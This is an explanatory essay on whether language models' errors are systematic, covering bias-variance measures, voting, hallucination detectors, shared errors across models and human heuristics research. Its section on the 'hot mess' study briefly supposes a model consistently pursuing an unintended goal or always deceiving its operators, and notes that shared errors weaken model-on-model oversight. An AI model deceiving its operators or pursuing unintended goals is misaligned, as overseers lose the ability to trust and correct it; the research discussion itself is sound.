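# Systematic errors in language models and whether they make failures predictable

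## What does it mean for a model's errors to be systematic?

A large language model generates text piece by piece, using statistical patterns in the writing it was trained on. Its false answers usually read as smoothly as its true ones. Some false answers recur every time someone repeats the question. Others vary between attempts, but many of these still cluster on one kind of question, such as the birthdays of little-known people.

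Whether such regularities make failures predictable is an open question. One suspected source of regular error is the category-level shortcut, in which a model answers from what is typical of a category instead of from the particular case. People use shortcuts in their judgements too, which psychologists call heuristics, and decades of experiments have mapped the mistakes that result. It is unclear how well those experimental methods carry over to machines, or whether an error taxonomy (a set of named error types with rules for assigning errors to them) would let a hospital or law firm predict the failures of a model it has not yet deployed.

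### Where the answers come from

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A complete answer produced this way is called a sample. An early pick changes the probabilities of all later tokens, so two samples for the same question can end up quite different. Operators control how random the picks are with a setting called temperature. Low values make the software pick the most likely tokens more often, and at zero it always picks the single most likely one. Even at zero, commercial services do not reliably return the same answer twice, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from the AI company Thinking Machines.

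For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Researchers usually call an answer like that a hallucination, but they disagree about what the word means. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed the text-based papers with the word in their titles at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025. Only 35 percent defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. In the wider literature, the term also covers unfaithful summaries, inconsistent reasoning and answers that openly express doubt.

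Doctors use the word "confabulation" for statements and actions that unintentionally fail to fit a patient's history or present situation, as *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* explains. Applied to a language model, it means a fluent, specific and false statement that the model produces when it lacks the relevant knowledge. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, defines it more broadly as any false content that a system presents with confidence, including text that contradicts the prompt or the system's own earlier output.

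*The Character of Confabulation* (ICML 2026) borrows Kopelman's 1987 clinical distinction between spontaneous confabulation, which is confident and elaborate, and provoked confabulation, which is brief and replies to a direct question. The paper applies this distinction to 200 answers from a small model on trivia questions. With step-by-step reasoning on, the model attempted every question and confabulated on 66 percent of them, while with reasoning off, it refused 69 percent. The clinical labels fit loosely, since every trivia answer replies to a direct question and a neurologist would call all of them provoked. The difference between the two modes is more useful, because it links how often the model confabulates to a setting that anyone can check in advance.

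### Bias, variance and what a vote can repair

A model's error is systematic if it recurs under stated conditions, either when the same question is sampled repeatedly or across a describable category of questions. Errors are called random when they vary from sample to sample and nobody has found a condition that predicts them. An error that seems random can therefore become systematic once someone finds what triggers it.

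In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measure how systematic a model's errors on a single question are by splitting the error into bias, the part due to its average answer being wrong, and variance, the part due to its answers scattering around that average. Textbooks usually estimate the two by retraining a model many times, but Hägele and colleagues keep one model fixed and vary the sampling and the example questions in the prompt.

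The arithmetic is simplest with squared error on multiple-choice answers. Write each answer as a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest (a "one-hot" list). If *y* is the correct list, *f* a sampled one and *m* the average of the samples, then

average of ‖*y* − *f*‖² = ‖*y* − *m*‖² + average of ‖*m* − *f*‖²

where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared differences. The term on the left is the total error. The first term on the right is the squared bias and the last is the variance. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total.

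Suppose option B is correct on two questions, and the model answers each of them ten times.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in ten samples | B once, C nine times | A twice, B four times, C twice, D twice |
| Average answer (A, B, C, D) | 0, 0.1, 0.9, 0 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Squared bias | 1.62 | 0.48 |
| Variance | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Total error | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.10 | 0.60 |
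| Most frequent answer | C, wrong | B, right |

On question 1, the average answer misses the correct list by 0.9 on B and 0.9 on C, so the squared bias is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. Nine of the samples are at a squared distance of 0.02 from the average and one is at 1.62, so the variance is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18. On question 2, the same steps give a squared bias of 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.48 and a variance of 0.72. For a whole test, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. The two questions together would score 0.90 / 3.00 = 0.30, while question 1 alone would score 0.10 and question 2 alone 0.60.

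Scores near 1 on this version of the measure arise only where the model is usually right and its occasional mistakes scatter. A model that guesses evenly among four options scores 0.50, because its squared bias and its variance are both 0.75. The squared bias is that high because an average spread evenly over the options is far from the right answer.

The standard remedy is a majority vote, which draws several samples and keeps the most frequent answer. On question 2, the correct option, B, leads with four votes against two for each rival, and drawing more samples makes it more likely to win. If the proportions in the table are the model's true probabilities, a vote over a hundred samples picks B about 99 times in 100, compared with 40 times in 100 for a single sample. Voting makes the result worse on question 1, where a single sample has a one-in-ten chance of being right and the majority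 of five samples has less than a one-in-a-hundred chance.

Liu (2026) states in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* that when a question has two possible answers, voting over repeated samples favours whichever answer has a probability above one half, right or wrong. With four options, the correct answer only has to outnumber each rival, which is why 40 percent was enough on question 2. Averaging the samples instead would have left the bias of 0.48 on that question, since Hägele and colleagues found that pooling answers reduces variance in proportion to the number of samples but does not change the bias. Voting removes that bias by discarding every answer except the most common one.

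Real tests contain many questions like question 1. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested voting on 198 hard science problems and found that it lowered accuracy on 57 percent of them for a small Qwen model and on 66 percent for a small Llama model. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama, because accuracy improved a great deal on a few problems. The averages alone therefore make voting look mildly helpful, even though it lowered accuracy on most problems.

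A cleverer rule for choosing among the samples also has limits, because it can't help when every sample is wrong. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) drew 16 answers per question from three models. In 57 percent of the cases where the majority was wrong, none of the 16 was right. The samples barely differed in an extreme case from *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), where models stood in for individual voters. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for over 99 percent of the voters, and five runs served the worst-represented group no better than one.

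Papers use different terms for this split. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent when 15 random samples and the model's most likely answer all give the same wrong meaning, and inconsistent otherwise. Checks that look for disagreement between samples perform at about chance level on self-consistent errors. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) uses "stubborn" and "transient" for much the same distinction.

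### One question or a whole category

So far this covers only repeated samples of one question, which the birthday example shows is too narrow. A model that produces a new date each time someone asks about an obscure person makes a random error on that question, but its errors across all such questions are extremely regular. If a model guesses evenly among 365 dates for each of a hundred strangers, it has about a 97 percent chance of getting at least 99 wrong. We could therefore forecast its score almost exactly without being able to predict which dates it will give.

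Kalai and colleagues quantify this idea. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in a model's training text appear there exactly once, they expect that before any later tuning the model will hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday facts. The forecast is for birthday facts as a category, and the evidence for it comes from counting facts in the training text, so sampling any one question more often would add no evidence.

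Errors can also recur across models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested many models on multiple-choice legal questions and found that models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was 84.3 percent accurate, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. In apparent contrast, Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where one Qwen model made a self-consistent error.

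The two figures measure different things. The Colombian figure covers only models that answered incorrectly, on a test with few wrong options per question. The figure from Tan and colleagues includes all the questions the second model got right, and its questions were open-ended, so there were many more ways to be wrong. A second model is therefore a reasonable check on whether an answer is wrong, but a poor one where both models tend to choose the same wrong option.

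The distinction between levels also answers an objection from medical text processing. In *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development*, Patterson, South and colleagues (2026) divide the errors of systems that extract data from patient records into systematic ones, which share a cause, and random ones, which have no single cause. They put hallucinations in a third category because the model generates them independently of what the record contains. But they also advise developers to test whether hallucinations vary with the wording of the prompt, the length of the input or the type of medical concept. If hallucinations vary with any of these, they are systematic at the level of the category, even if each one looks arbitrary.

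### Occurrence, direction and content

An error can be predictable in its occurrence, direction or content, and in practice one of these can be predictable without the others. Occurrence is whether an error happens at all. Direction is which way it leans, such as too high or too low, or towards one group or another. Content is the exact wrong answer.

On question 1 in the table, all three are predictable, since the model will very probably be wrong and will very probably answer C. With the birthdays, only occurrence is. An example from Kalai and colleagues falls in between. They asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. In ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, and two other assistants from early 2025 did no better, with answers as high as 7. After a few trials, an observer could have predicted that the next answer would be wrong and too high, but not which number it would be.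 The example covers only one word and a handful of trials, but it shows that the direction of errors can be regular while their content varies.

Separating the three targets resolves an apparent conflict in the literature between the idea that errors can be forecast and a definition that makes some of them arbitrary. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) reserve "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices. In their example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. They attribute consistent errors, such as misconceptions absorbed from the training data, to a different mechanism.

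When a model's errors are not systematic, their content is nearly impossible to predict, but their occurrence can still be predicted to some extent. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a Llama model what the protein STARD10 does, one answer said it inhibits a growth-signalling pathway, another said it organises the cell's skeleton, and a third said it suppresses an enzyme of genetic recombination. The protein actually transports lipids, and nobody could have predicted the second answer from the first. Their method scores a question by how widely the meanings of its sampled answers vary, so it uses the arbitrariness of the answers to detect likely errors. It reached an average AUROC of 0.79 at identifying wrong answers. That figure is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, and 0.5 would be chance. However, the method has to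 run the model on the question first, whereas a forecast before deployment must work from a description of the questions to come.

Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" in almost the opposite sense from the 2024 paper. They call an error a confabulation if the model never gives the right answer or admits doubt, however the tester changes the phrasing, instructions or sampling settings. If some variant does produce the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. One more paraphrase can always turn a confabulation into an illusion, so the label depends on how many variants the tester tries, but in their data it stabilized after about ten. Across sampling conditions, the labels agreed 85 percent of the time, while a Llama model's responses matched word for word only 34 percent of the time. Some differently worded responses will have given the same wrong answer, so the gap overstates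 how much the content changed. The broad sense of confabulation covers both papers' cases without specifying whether a given error repeats, which has to be measured.

If someone deciding whether to deploy a model knows which categories of question it gets wrong, they can keep those questions away from it or send them to a person. If they know the direction of the errors, they can correct for it, or at least judge who would be harmed. If they know the content of the errors, they can build a specific test or filter. NIST illustrates the stakes with a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. Patterson and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, where one fix can resolve many failures, from random ones, where it is sensible to document the remaining error rate and decide whether the use can tolerate it.

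An accuracy score does not distinguish systematic errors from scattered ones. Suppose two models each answer 95 percent of a hospital's test questions correctly. One makes scattered mistakes, many of which can be caught by running the model again or taking a majority vote across several runs. The other is wrong in the same way on every question about one uncommon drug. Once the staff know this, the second model may well be the safer choice, because they can look up those questions elsewhere. Until then, the model may seem reliable on those questions because it gives the same wrong answers on every run.

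## How much of model error is systematic?

The systematic share of a model's error varies too much with the task, the length of the model's reasoning and the scoring rule for a single percentage to mean much. Hägele and colleagues, who made the most direct attempt to measure it, found that errors become more scattered the longer a model works. In other experiments, models repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, and models from rival companies gave it too.

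### The hot mess study

AI safety researchers have long worried that a powerful system will consistently pursue a goal its makers did not intend. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggested in a blog post that more intelligent entities may behave less coherently, so an advanced AI might instead fail by being a "hot mess". Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, measured this incoherence by the share of total error that is variance, which they call error-incoherence.

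They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, all of which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They did the work in the summer of 2025, and none of these models is now among the strongest.

GPQA and MMLU are multiple-choice tests, the first on graduate-level science and the second on general knowledge. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real faults in software projects, using automatic checks called unit tests. A set of safety questions, written by a language model, covers matters such as how the tested model would react to being disconnected. The team also trained small models on an artificial task, imitating an optimiser (a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface).

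The researchers generally drew at least 30 samples per question, each with a new random seed. On GPQA and MMLU, the examples in the prompt also changed between samples, which accounts for some of the variance. On SWE-bench, they recorded which unit tests each attempt passed and measured how far the result was from passing every test.

In all of these settings, outcomes varied more when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Models tend to reason longer on hard questions, so the trend could simply mean that their answers vary more on those questions. To control for this, the team split the samples for each question at the median length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. This comparison removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it does not establish what causes the pattern. On some questions, a short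 argument may make only one option look plausible, while longer arguments can support several. The questions themselves would then make long samples vary more, whichever model produced them.

The effect of model size on the consistency of errors depended on how hard the questions were. The team grouped the MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them, with longer reasoning indicating a harder question (parameters are the numbers a model learns in training). Larger models were more accurate on every group. Their errors became more consistent on the easy questions, but on the hardest group they stayed about as scattered or became slightly more so, though the trend there is noisy. Bias shrank at a similar rate in all the groups, while variance shrank much more slowly on the hard questions. In the artificial task, too, bias fell faster than variance as models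 got larger.

Raising the reasoning budget, a setting in commercial services that gives a model more room to reason, slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that the extra room helps models backtrack and correct mistakes. Averaging many attempts also lowered error-incoherence, because it reduces variance but not bias. The team tested this on o4-mini with 320 samples per GPQA question, averaged in groups of up to 32. An agent acting in the world can rarely use this remedy, because it often cannot undo an action and try again.

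### From benchmark variance to future accidents

In a blog post about the study, Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing a goal nobody trained it to have. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

*Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post by the LessWrong user RobertM, disputes both the measure and the inference. Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can be high in a model that rarely fails. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Nearly all of its error is variance, but it could still coherently pursue a harmful goal. By contrast, a broken program that gives the same output for every input counts as extremely coherent. RobertM also reads the results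 on model size as mixed at best. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for instance, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions.

One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team then revised its wording, from "incoherence" in the conference abstract to "error-incoherence" in the later paper. The revised blog post describes the relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent and the result on long tasks as the most robust finding.

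That result holds despite RobertM's objections, but it gives limited support to the forecast about accidents. The benchmark questions have known right answers, and nothing suggests that training led the models to prefer other ones. Hägele and colleagues believe that none of their tasks involved a badly specified training objective. They worry that where the objective is wrong, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve. Consistent pursuit of a wrong goal was therefore unlikely to appear in the setting they measured. A model that always deceived its operators in the same way would register as biased only on a test where the deception changed its score.

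An agent's errors can also vary between runs even if it behaves consistently within each one. An agent that pursued a different mistaken aim to the end of each run would have high error-incoherence, yet each run on its own would look like purposeful misbehaviour. The results better support the narrower and more practical conclusion that one successful trial on a long task is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

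### A constant risk of failure on long tasks

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of such failures in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). It draws on tests by the evaluation organisation METR, which rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Ord suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in that human working time. Statisticians call this chance a hazard rate. If it is constant, then

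probability of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed on 25 percent of two-hour tasks and about 6 percent of four-hour tasks. To get 80 percent reliability, its users would have to keep to tasks of 19 minutes or less, and for 99 percent to tasks of about 52 seconds. A constant hazard is what one would expect if a long task is a chain of steps and a mistake at any of them ruins the whole.

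The model predicts how often an agent will fail, but not at which step. Under this model, an agent that has worked well for an hour is as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has just started.

Even a perfect fit to the curve would not show how much of the failure is systematic. An agent with a 50 percent success rate on one-hour tasks might succeed on half of its attempts at every task, or it might always succeed on half of the tasks and always fail on the others. Someone could list the tasks to avoid only in the second case, and telling the two cases apart requires running the same task repeatedly.

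The scoring rule also affects how systematic errors appear. If an agent fails a task with probability *q* and is scored pass or fail, the squared bias is *q*² and the variance is *q*(1 − *q*), so error-incoherence is 1 − *q*. An agent that fails 95 percent of the time, at a different step on every run, would have an error-incoherence of 0.05 and appear almost perfectly consistent, because a pass-or-fail score records only whether it failed, not how. Hägele and colleagues recover some of this detail on SWE-bench by scoring each unit test separately.

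### Errors that survive resampling

In one study of numerical estimates, model errors were mostly systematic, almost the opposite of the hot mess. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. They measured errors in powers of ten. For the typical model, 91 percent of the variance in error came from differences in its average error between questions, and only 9 percent came from scatter between samples. Its error-incoherence was therefore at most about 0.09. Averaging 30 answers cut the error by 1.7 percent, but would have cut it by 74 to 79 percent if the answers had scattered evenly around the truth.

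Some of this error has a predictable direction. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching at about two million. But a straight-line trend of this kind explained only about 17 percent of the repeated error. A correction learned from questions with known answers removed a model's overall bias but not its errors on individual questions. Three rounds of debate between copies of a model reduced their disagreement by 93 percent but hardly changed the repeated error, so accuracy improved little.

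The models were fairly small and ran with extended reasoning off, which fits the finding that errors vary less when reasoning is short. Raising the sampling temperature changed the error of the averaged answers by at most about 1 percent, so a low temperature does not explain the repeated errors.

Repeated errors are a particular problem for detectors that look for disagreement between samples. The best known of these is semantic entropy, the method Farquhar and colleagues used to detect arbitrary errors. It works as follows:

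1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A separate language model judges whether one answer implies another, and two answers that imply each other go into the same group, however differently they read.
3. Work out the probability *p* of each group, most simply as its share of the samples.
4. Calculate the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where Σ means the sum over all the groups. It is zero when every answer means the same thing and rises as the answers spread over more meanings.

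The two multiple-choice questions in the earlier table show how the entropy-based detector can fail. On question 1, the model chose the wrong option C nine times and the right option B once, which gives an entropy of 0.33. On question 2, it chose the right option four times and each of the other three twice, which gives 1.33, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four options. The detector would therefore flag question 2, where the most frequent answer is right, and pass question 1, where it is wrong. If all ten samples on question 1 had been C, the entropy would be zero, the same as for a question the model always answers correctly.

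Tan and colleagues measured how self-consistency affects the detection of wrong answers. They built test sets in which the wrong answers were either all self-consistent or all varied between samples, and scored several detectors on each by AUROC. The ranges below cover four models and two sets of trivia and science questions.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
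| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability the model assigned to its answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, with a second model's internal activity added | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was bound to do badly on the self-consistent set, which contains only errors on which all the samples agree. It can even score below 0.5, because some correct answers vary in meaning across samples and so get higher entropy than the errors. The trained classifier's decline is more informative, because the classifier doesn't compare samples, yet it is also worse at distinguishing errors from correct answers when the errors are repeated.

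Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. On short factual questions, a growing share of the remaining error is therefore systematic, which matches what Hägele and colleagues found for easy questions.

A model can also be confidently wrong on a question it can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that small open models answered correctly on repeated attempts, then added a short preamble, such as a child asking for help with a big school project. The models then got some of the questions wrong, and in 10 to 40 percent of those errors the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. *HACK* (2025) later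 reported 9 to 43 percent. These errors are not confabulations in the sense of filling a gap in knowledge, because the models could answer the questions correctly without the preamble.

To test whether such errors were noise, Simhi and colleagues compared the school-project preamble with another about two students taking a test. For a Llama model on trivia, 27 percent of the questions with a high-certainty error under either preamble had one under both. Random selections of the model's errors overlapped by less than 4 percent. Chance cannot explain that difference, but most of the high-certainty errors appeared under only one preamble. Rewording the prompt might therefore expose errors that repeating it probably would not.

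### The same mistake from different models

Asking a second model is less useful as a safeguard against a model's repeated errors if both models make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share errors, using the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random picks among the wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random picks.

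Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the models that answered most alike were similar in ability but not necessarily from the same company.

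Some of this agreement can arise without common training data. Test writers choose tempting wrong options, and two readers who lack the same knowledge can easily fall for the same one. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *VakyArth*, deliberately included such options in a test of implied meaning in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In one item, a teacher tells a pupil that he has conquered a fort by passing an exam, and a literal reader would conclude that he won a real fort. When a question had a clearly literal wrong option, the models chose it in 59.1 percent of their wrong answers, compared with 33.3 percent expected by chance. Someone who knows how the questions work can therefore predict that errors will tend to be literal, and can often predict the exact wrong answer. On a harder format, in which models judge whether one sentence follows from another, all four models in the comparison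 failed on 24.7 percent of the items.

On the Colombian test, models also regularly missed questions whose right answer was "both" or "none of the above", apparently because they were biased toward concrete options. But some of the other questions that nearly every model missed depended on a document left out of the prompt or a ruling too recent for the training data. Those failures could be predicted without a theory of how models work.

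Models also tend to make similar errors on questions that aren't multiple choice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 5.2 percent of the problems, and no vote or other rule for choosing among their answers can solve those. A standard statistical model that used only the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on about 2 percent, so the pairwise correlations understated how often the whole group fails together.

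Question format made a large difference. Chen took 79 GPQA questions, each of which at least one model had answered correctly as multiple choice, and removed the options. All the models then failed the same 10 questions. Options let a weak model guess right, which hides gaps in knowledge that all the models share. The counts are small, and models that all fail a question can still give different wrong answers.

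Shared errors limit how well one model can check another. If two models were each wrong on 10 percent of four-option questions, and their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the second model would repeat about 3 percent of the first one's errors. If the second model instead missed half of the questions the first one missed, and picked the same wrong option on 60 percent of those, it would repeat 30 percent of the first one's errors. Comparing the two models' answers would not catch any of the repeated errors, because the answers would match.

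Kim, Garg and colleagues found a related distortion when they used one model's answers as the answer key for others. The judge marked shared mistakes as correct, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

A checker that works differently may help more than another checker of the same kind. In the last row of the table above, for example, the second model supplied its internal activity instead of an answer. *Theoria* (2026) compares a method that verifies a solution through a series of rewriting steps with two models that judge the solution as a whole. All three were about equally precise, but any two shared only 14 to 36 percent of their combined errors. These percentages are rough because only 15 problems caused any errors.

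### When errors are mostly bias and when mostly variance

Errors are mostly bias when the model is more likely to give one particular wrong answer than the right one. This is common when the model does little reasoning before it answers, as with numerical estimates, widespread misconceptions and phrases that are easy to take too literally. Errors are more often variance when the model can do the task but has many chances to make a mistake, as in long calculations and software work. Increasing a model's size seems to reduce variance faster on easy questions than on hard ones, so a stronger model's remaining mistakes on simple facts may be more likely to be systematic than its mistakes on long problems.

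On multiple-choice questions, the split between systematic error and variance can be calculated exactly. If the model gives the right answer with probability *p*, and Σ*p*ᵢ² is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the options, the total squared error is 2(1 − *p*) and the variance is 1 − Σ*p*ᵢ². Variance is more than half of the error whenever the model gives the right answer more often than any other, but not every time. On these questions, a majority vote over enough samples will also find the right answer.

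## How did research on human heuristics and biases predict errors?

Sampling one question many times can show that a model repeats a mistake, but not which other questions it will get wrong. Predicting those errors requires some idea of the rule behind the mistake. Psychologists have looked for such rules in human judgement since about 1970.

The best-known attempt to predict errors in human judgment is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's heuristics-and-biases programme. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes three heuristics. People who use representativeness judge how likely something is to belong to a category by how closely it resembles a typical member. People who use availability judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People who use anchoring estimate a number by starting from a value already at hand and adjusting it. These heuristics save effort and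 usually work, but they cause "systematic and predictable errors".

In his 2002 Nobel lecture, Kahneman repeated an analogy from early work on heuristics. People judge the distance of a mountain partly by how blurred its outline looks. Blur is a useful cue, but relying on it makes mountains seem too far away in fog and too close on a clear day. Anyone who knows that people rely on blur, and knows the weather, can therefore predict the direction of the error.

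### Cases where the shortcut and the right answer disagree

When a heuristic and the correct rule give the same answer, an observer cannot tell which one a person used. The experimenters therefore designed cases in which the two give different answers.

A well-known example is the Tom W. study, which Kahneman and Tversky (1973) reported in *On the Psychology of Prediction*. They wrote a sketch of an imaginary graduate student who is intelligent but not very creative, likes order, makes corny puns and has little feel for other people. They designed it to resemble students in small fields more than students in large ones. Three groups then did different tasks:

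- **Base rates:** 69 people estimated what percentage of first-year graduate students in the United States were in each of nine fields.
- **Similarity:** 65 people read the sketch and ranked the fields by how similar Tom was to a typical student in each.
- **Prediction:** 114 psychology graduate students read the sketch and ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. They also learned that a psychologist had written it when Tom was at school, using projective tests, in which people respond to ambiguous material such as inkblots.

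The table shows five of the nine fields. A rank of 1 means most similar or most likely.

| Field | Estimated share of students | Average similarity rank | Average likelihood rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |

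Across the nine fields, the correlation between likelihood and similarity was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation between likelihood and the estimated size of the field was −0.65, so the students tended to think Tom was more likely to be in smaller fields.

More than 95 percent of the psychology students judged computer science a more likely field than humanities and education, which had almost three times as many students by the base-rate group's estimates. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, an accurate sketch could have justified this judgment if it fit computer science students about three times as often as students of humanities and education. But the psychology students had little faith in such sketches. Their median estimate was that predictions based on projective tests would name the right field 23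 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for always naming the largest field.

In a follow-up study with five more sketches, Kahneman and Tversky told some participants that predictions from such sketches were right about 55 percent of the time, and told others 27 percent. Participants who heard the lower figure were less confident but did not give the base rates significantly more weight. For every sketch, the correlation between likelihood and similarity was at least 0.88. The correlation between likelihood and field size ranged from −0.35 to 0.62, depending on whether the sketch resembled students in large fields.

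The participants also predicted the field of a student called Don, about whom they knew nothing. This time, the correlation between judged likelihood and field size was 0.74. They evidently knew the base rates but made little use of them when they had a description.

Another of the 1973 experiments made it possible to calculate how much the base rates should have mattered. Participants read descriptions of men from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer. Some participants learned that the group contained 70 engineers, and others that it contained 30. Under Bayes' rule,

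odds after reading = odds before reading × *R*

where *R* is how many times more often the description fits an engineer than a lawyer. The odds before reading were 70/30 for some participants and 30/70 for the others. Since *R* is the same for both, their final odds should differ by a factor of (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or 5.44, whatever the description. If participants who were told of 30 engineers gave a man a 50 percent chance of being one, the others should have said 84 percent. The actual averages were 50 and 55 percent.

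One description, of a man called Dick, was designed to be uninformative, so the right answers were still 30 and 70 percent. Participants gave those answers when they had no description, but after reading about Dick, both groups gave a median answer of 50 percent.

In these experiments, one group's similarity ratings predicted the direction of another group's errors, and often which field that group would rank first. The experiments could not show how often such errors happen in ordinary life, because the experimenters picked cases where similarity was misleading. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that the outcome best fitting a description is often also the most likely. Because the correlations compare group averages, they also do not show how well similarity predicts one person's full ranking.

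### Answering an easier question

In *Representativeness Revisited*, Kahneman and Frederick (2002) proposed a general mechanism called attribute substitution, in which a person who has to judge one attribute of a thing instead judges a related attribute that comes to mind more easily, usually without noticing. For example, someone asked what proportion of long-distance relationships end within a year may instead consider how easily they can think of such break-ups. In the Tom W. study, the students were asked to judge probability but apparently judged similarity.

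The Tom W. design can test for other substitutions. One group answers the question of interest, and a separate group answers the suspected substitute question. If the two groups' answers match even where they should differ, the first group probably answered the substitute question instead.

Kahneman describes a second test, about a woman called Linda. She is 31, outspoken and bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination. Some participants ranked eight descriptions of her present life by how well they fitted her, and others ranked them by probability. The two groups' average rankings had a correlation of 0.99. In the group judging fit, 85 percent ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", and 89 percent did so in the group judging probability. People can reasonably think the longer description fits her better, but it cannot be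 more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

People can also catch such a mistake before they answer. Kahneman therefore attributes the error both to the quick intuition that produces the wrong answer and to the slower, deliberate reasoning that fails to correct it. The participants in these two studies were graduate students who knew the relevant statistics. In other experiments, people used base rates more when told to think like statisticians, and they reasoned statistically more often about games of chance than about people's psychology. Predicting errors therefore requires considering whether anything in the question will remind people of the right rule.

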